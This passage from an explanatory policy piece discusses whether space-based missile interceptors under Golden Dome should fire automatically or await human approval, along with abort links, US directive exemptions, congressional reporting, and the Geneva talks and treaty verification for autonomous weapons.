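This works when a crisis builds over hours or days. In an attack without warning, nobody could gather independent evidence and raise the level within 35 seconds, so commanders have to decide beforehand what the orbiting interceptors will do then. If they require human approval in peacetime, a surprise missile may get past the first layer, and the later layers will face separate warheads and perhaps decoys. If they allow automatic fire in peacetime, software that mistakes a satellite launch for an attack could start a war. Human approval seems the better choice for one or a few missiles, with other layers behind. It is harder to justify for a large surprise attack, when the later layers might run out of interceptors.

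An abort command would ease the problem. In the example, the interceptor flies for 100 seconds, so an officer who could still turn it away would have most of that time in addition to the 35 seconds before launch. The shield could launch on a doubtful track, and people could confirm the target during the interceptor's flight. This would waste some interceptors, and other countries might find the launches alarming. The abort link would also have to work during an attack, while the enemy tried to jam it.

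An opponent will try to discover whatever rule the programme adopts. An opponent who knew that ten simultaneous launches triggered automatic fire could launch nine, or launch ten harmless rockets to make the shield use up its interceptors.

The orbiting interceptors probably would not qualify for the exemption in Directive 3000.09, which is for the local defence of an installation or a crewed platform. If they can fire automatically, they would therefore probably need the senior review, unless the deputy secretary waives it. The broader exemption in the Coons bill could cover them if an operator supervised them.

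The Senate committee's defence bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would add some oversight. Its contents list includes a section on limiting funds "pending independent analysis of space-based missile defense capability" and another on annual reporting about Golden Dome. An annual report would come far too late to correct a bad engagement, but Congress could use it to review the rule about raising the level, because engineers will build that rule into the system over several years. Congress could ask for the report to include the rule, in a classified annex if necessary, and the results of exercises in which testers introduced a false raid.

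### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a UN convention that restricts certain conventional weapons. A formal group of government experts took over the talks in 2017. Decisions require consensus, so any one state can block an agreement.

A conference met from 16 to 21 November 2026 to consider the next step. Its draft text dealt with human judgment and control. Most states favoured a treaty, but Russia and the United States objected. The talks now have a mandate until 2028.

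The draft's use of both "judgment" and "control" matters because American policy separates them. According to the Congressional Research Service, a commander can exercise judgment by deciding to use a weapon in a certain place, without controlling it afterwards. A treaty that also required control could oblige a state to keep some means of stopping the weapon, depending on how the treaty defined "control". If states agreed on both words without defining them, they would probably carry their disagreement into the treaty.

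Supporters of new rules worry about accidents, accountability, and whether autonomous weapons can distinguish civilians from soldiers and avoid excessive harm. About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations had called for a complete ban by March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. The ICRC instead proposes a treaty that would ban some of these weapons and restrict the rest.

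The United States does not support a ban. In a 2018 paper, it argued that automated identification and engagement can make strikes more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. This may well be true of some autonomous weapons, so it is a good argument against banning all of them. It is a weaker argument against limits on area, duration and type of target, because a state could still use an accurate weapon in the conditions where tests had shown it to be accurate. In 2023 the US State Department instead issued a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. The declaration is not a treaty, but it can spread good practice, and 58 states had endorsed it by November 2024.

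Enforcing a treaty would be difficult even if every state signed one. Inspectors can count missile launchers, but they can't tell from outside whether the software requires approval before firing, and a crew can change the mode seconds after the inspectors leave. Each government would mostly have to police its own forces, and other governments might learn of a violation only after an accident, if at all. Negotiators could reduce this problem by requiring states to record each engagement and share the records with investigators after a civilian or neutral aircraft is hit. Air accident investigators already rely on flight recorders similarly, and a state could accept this rule without revealing how its classifier works.
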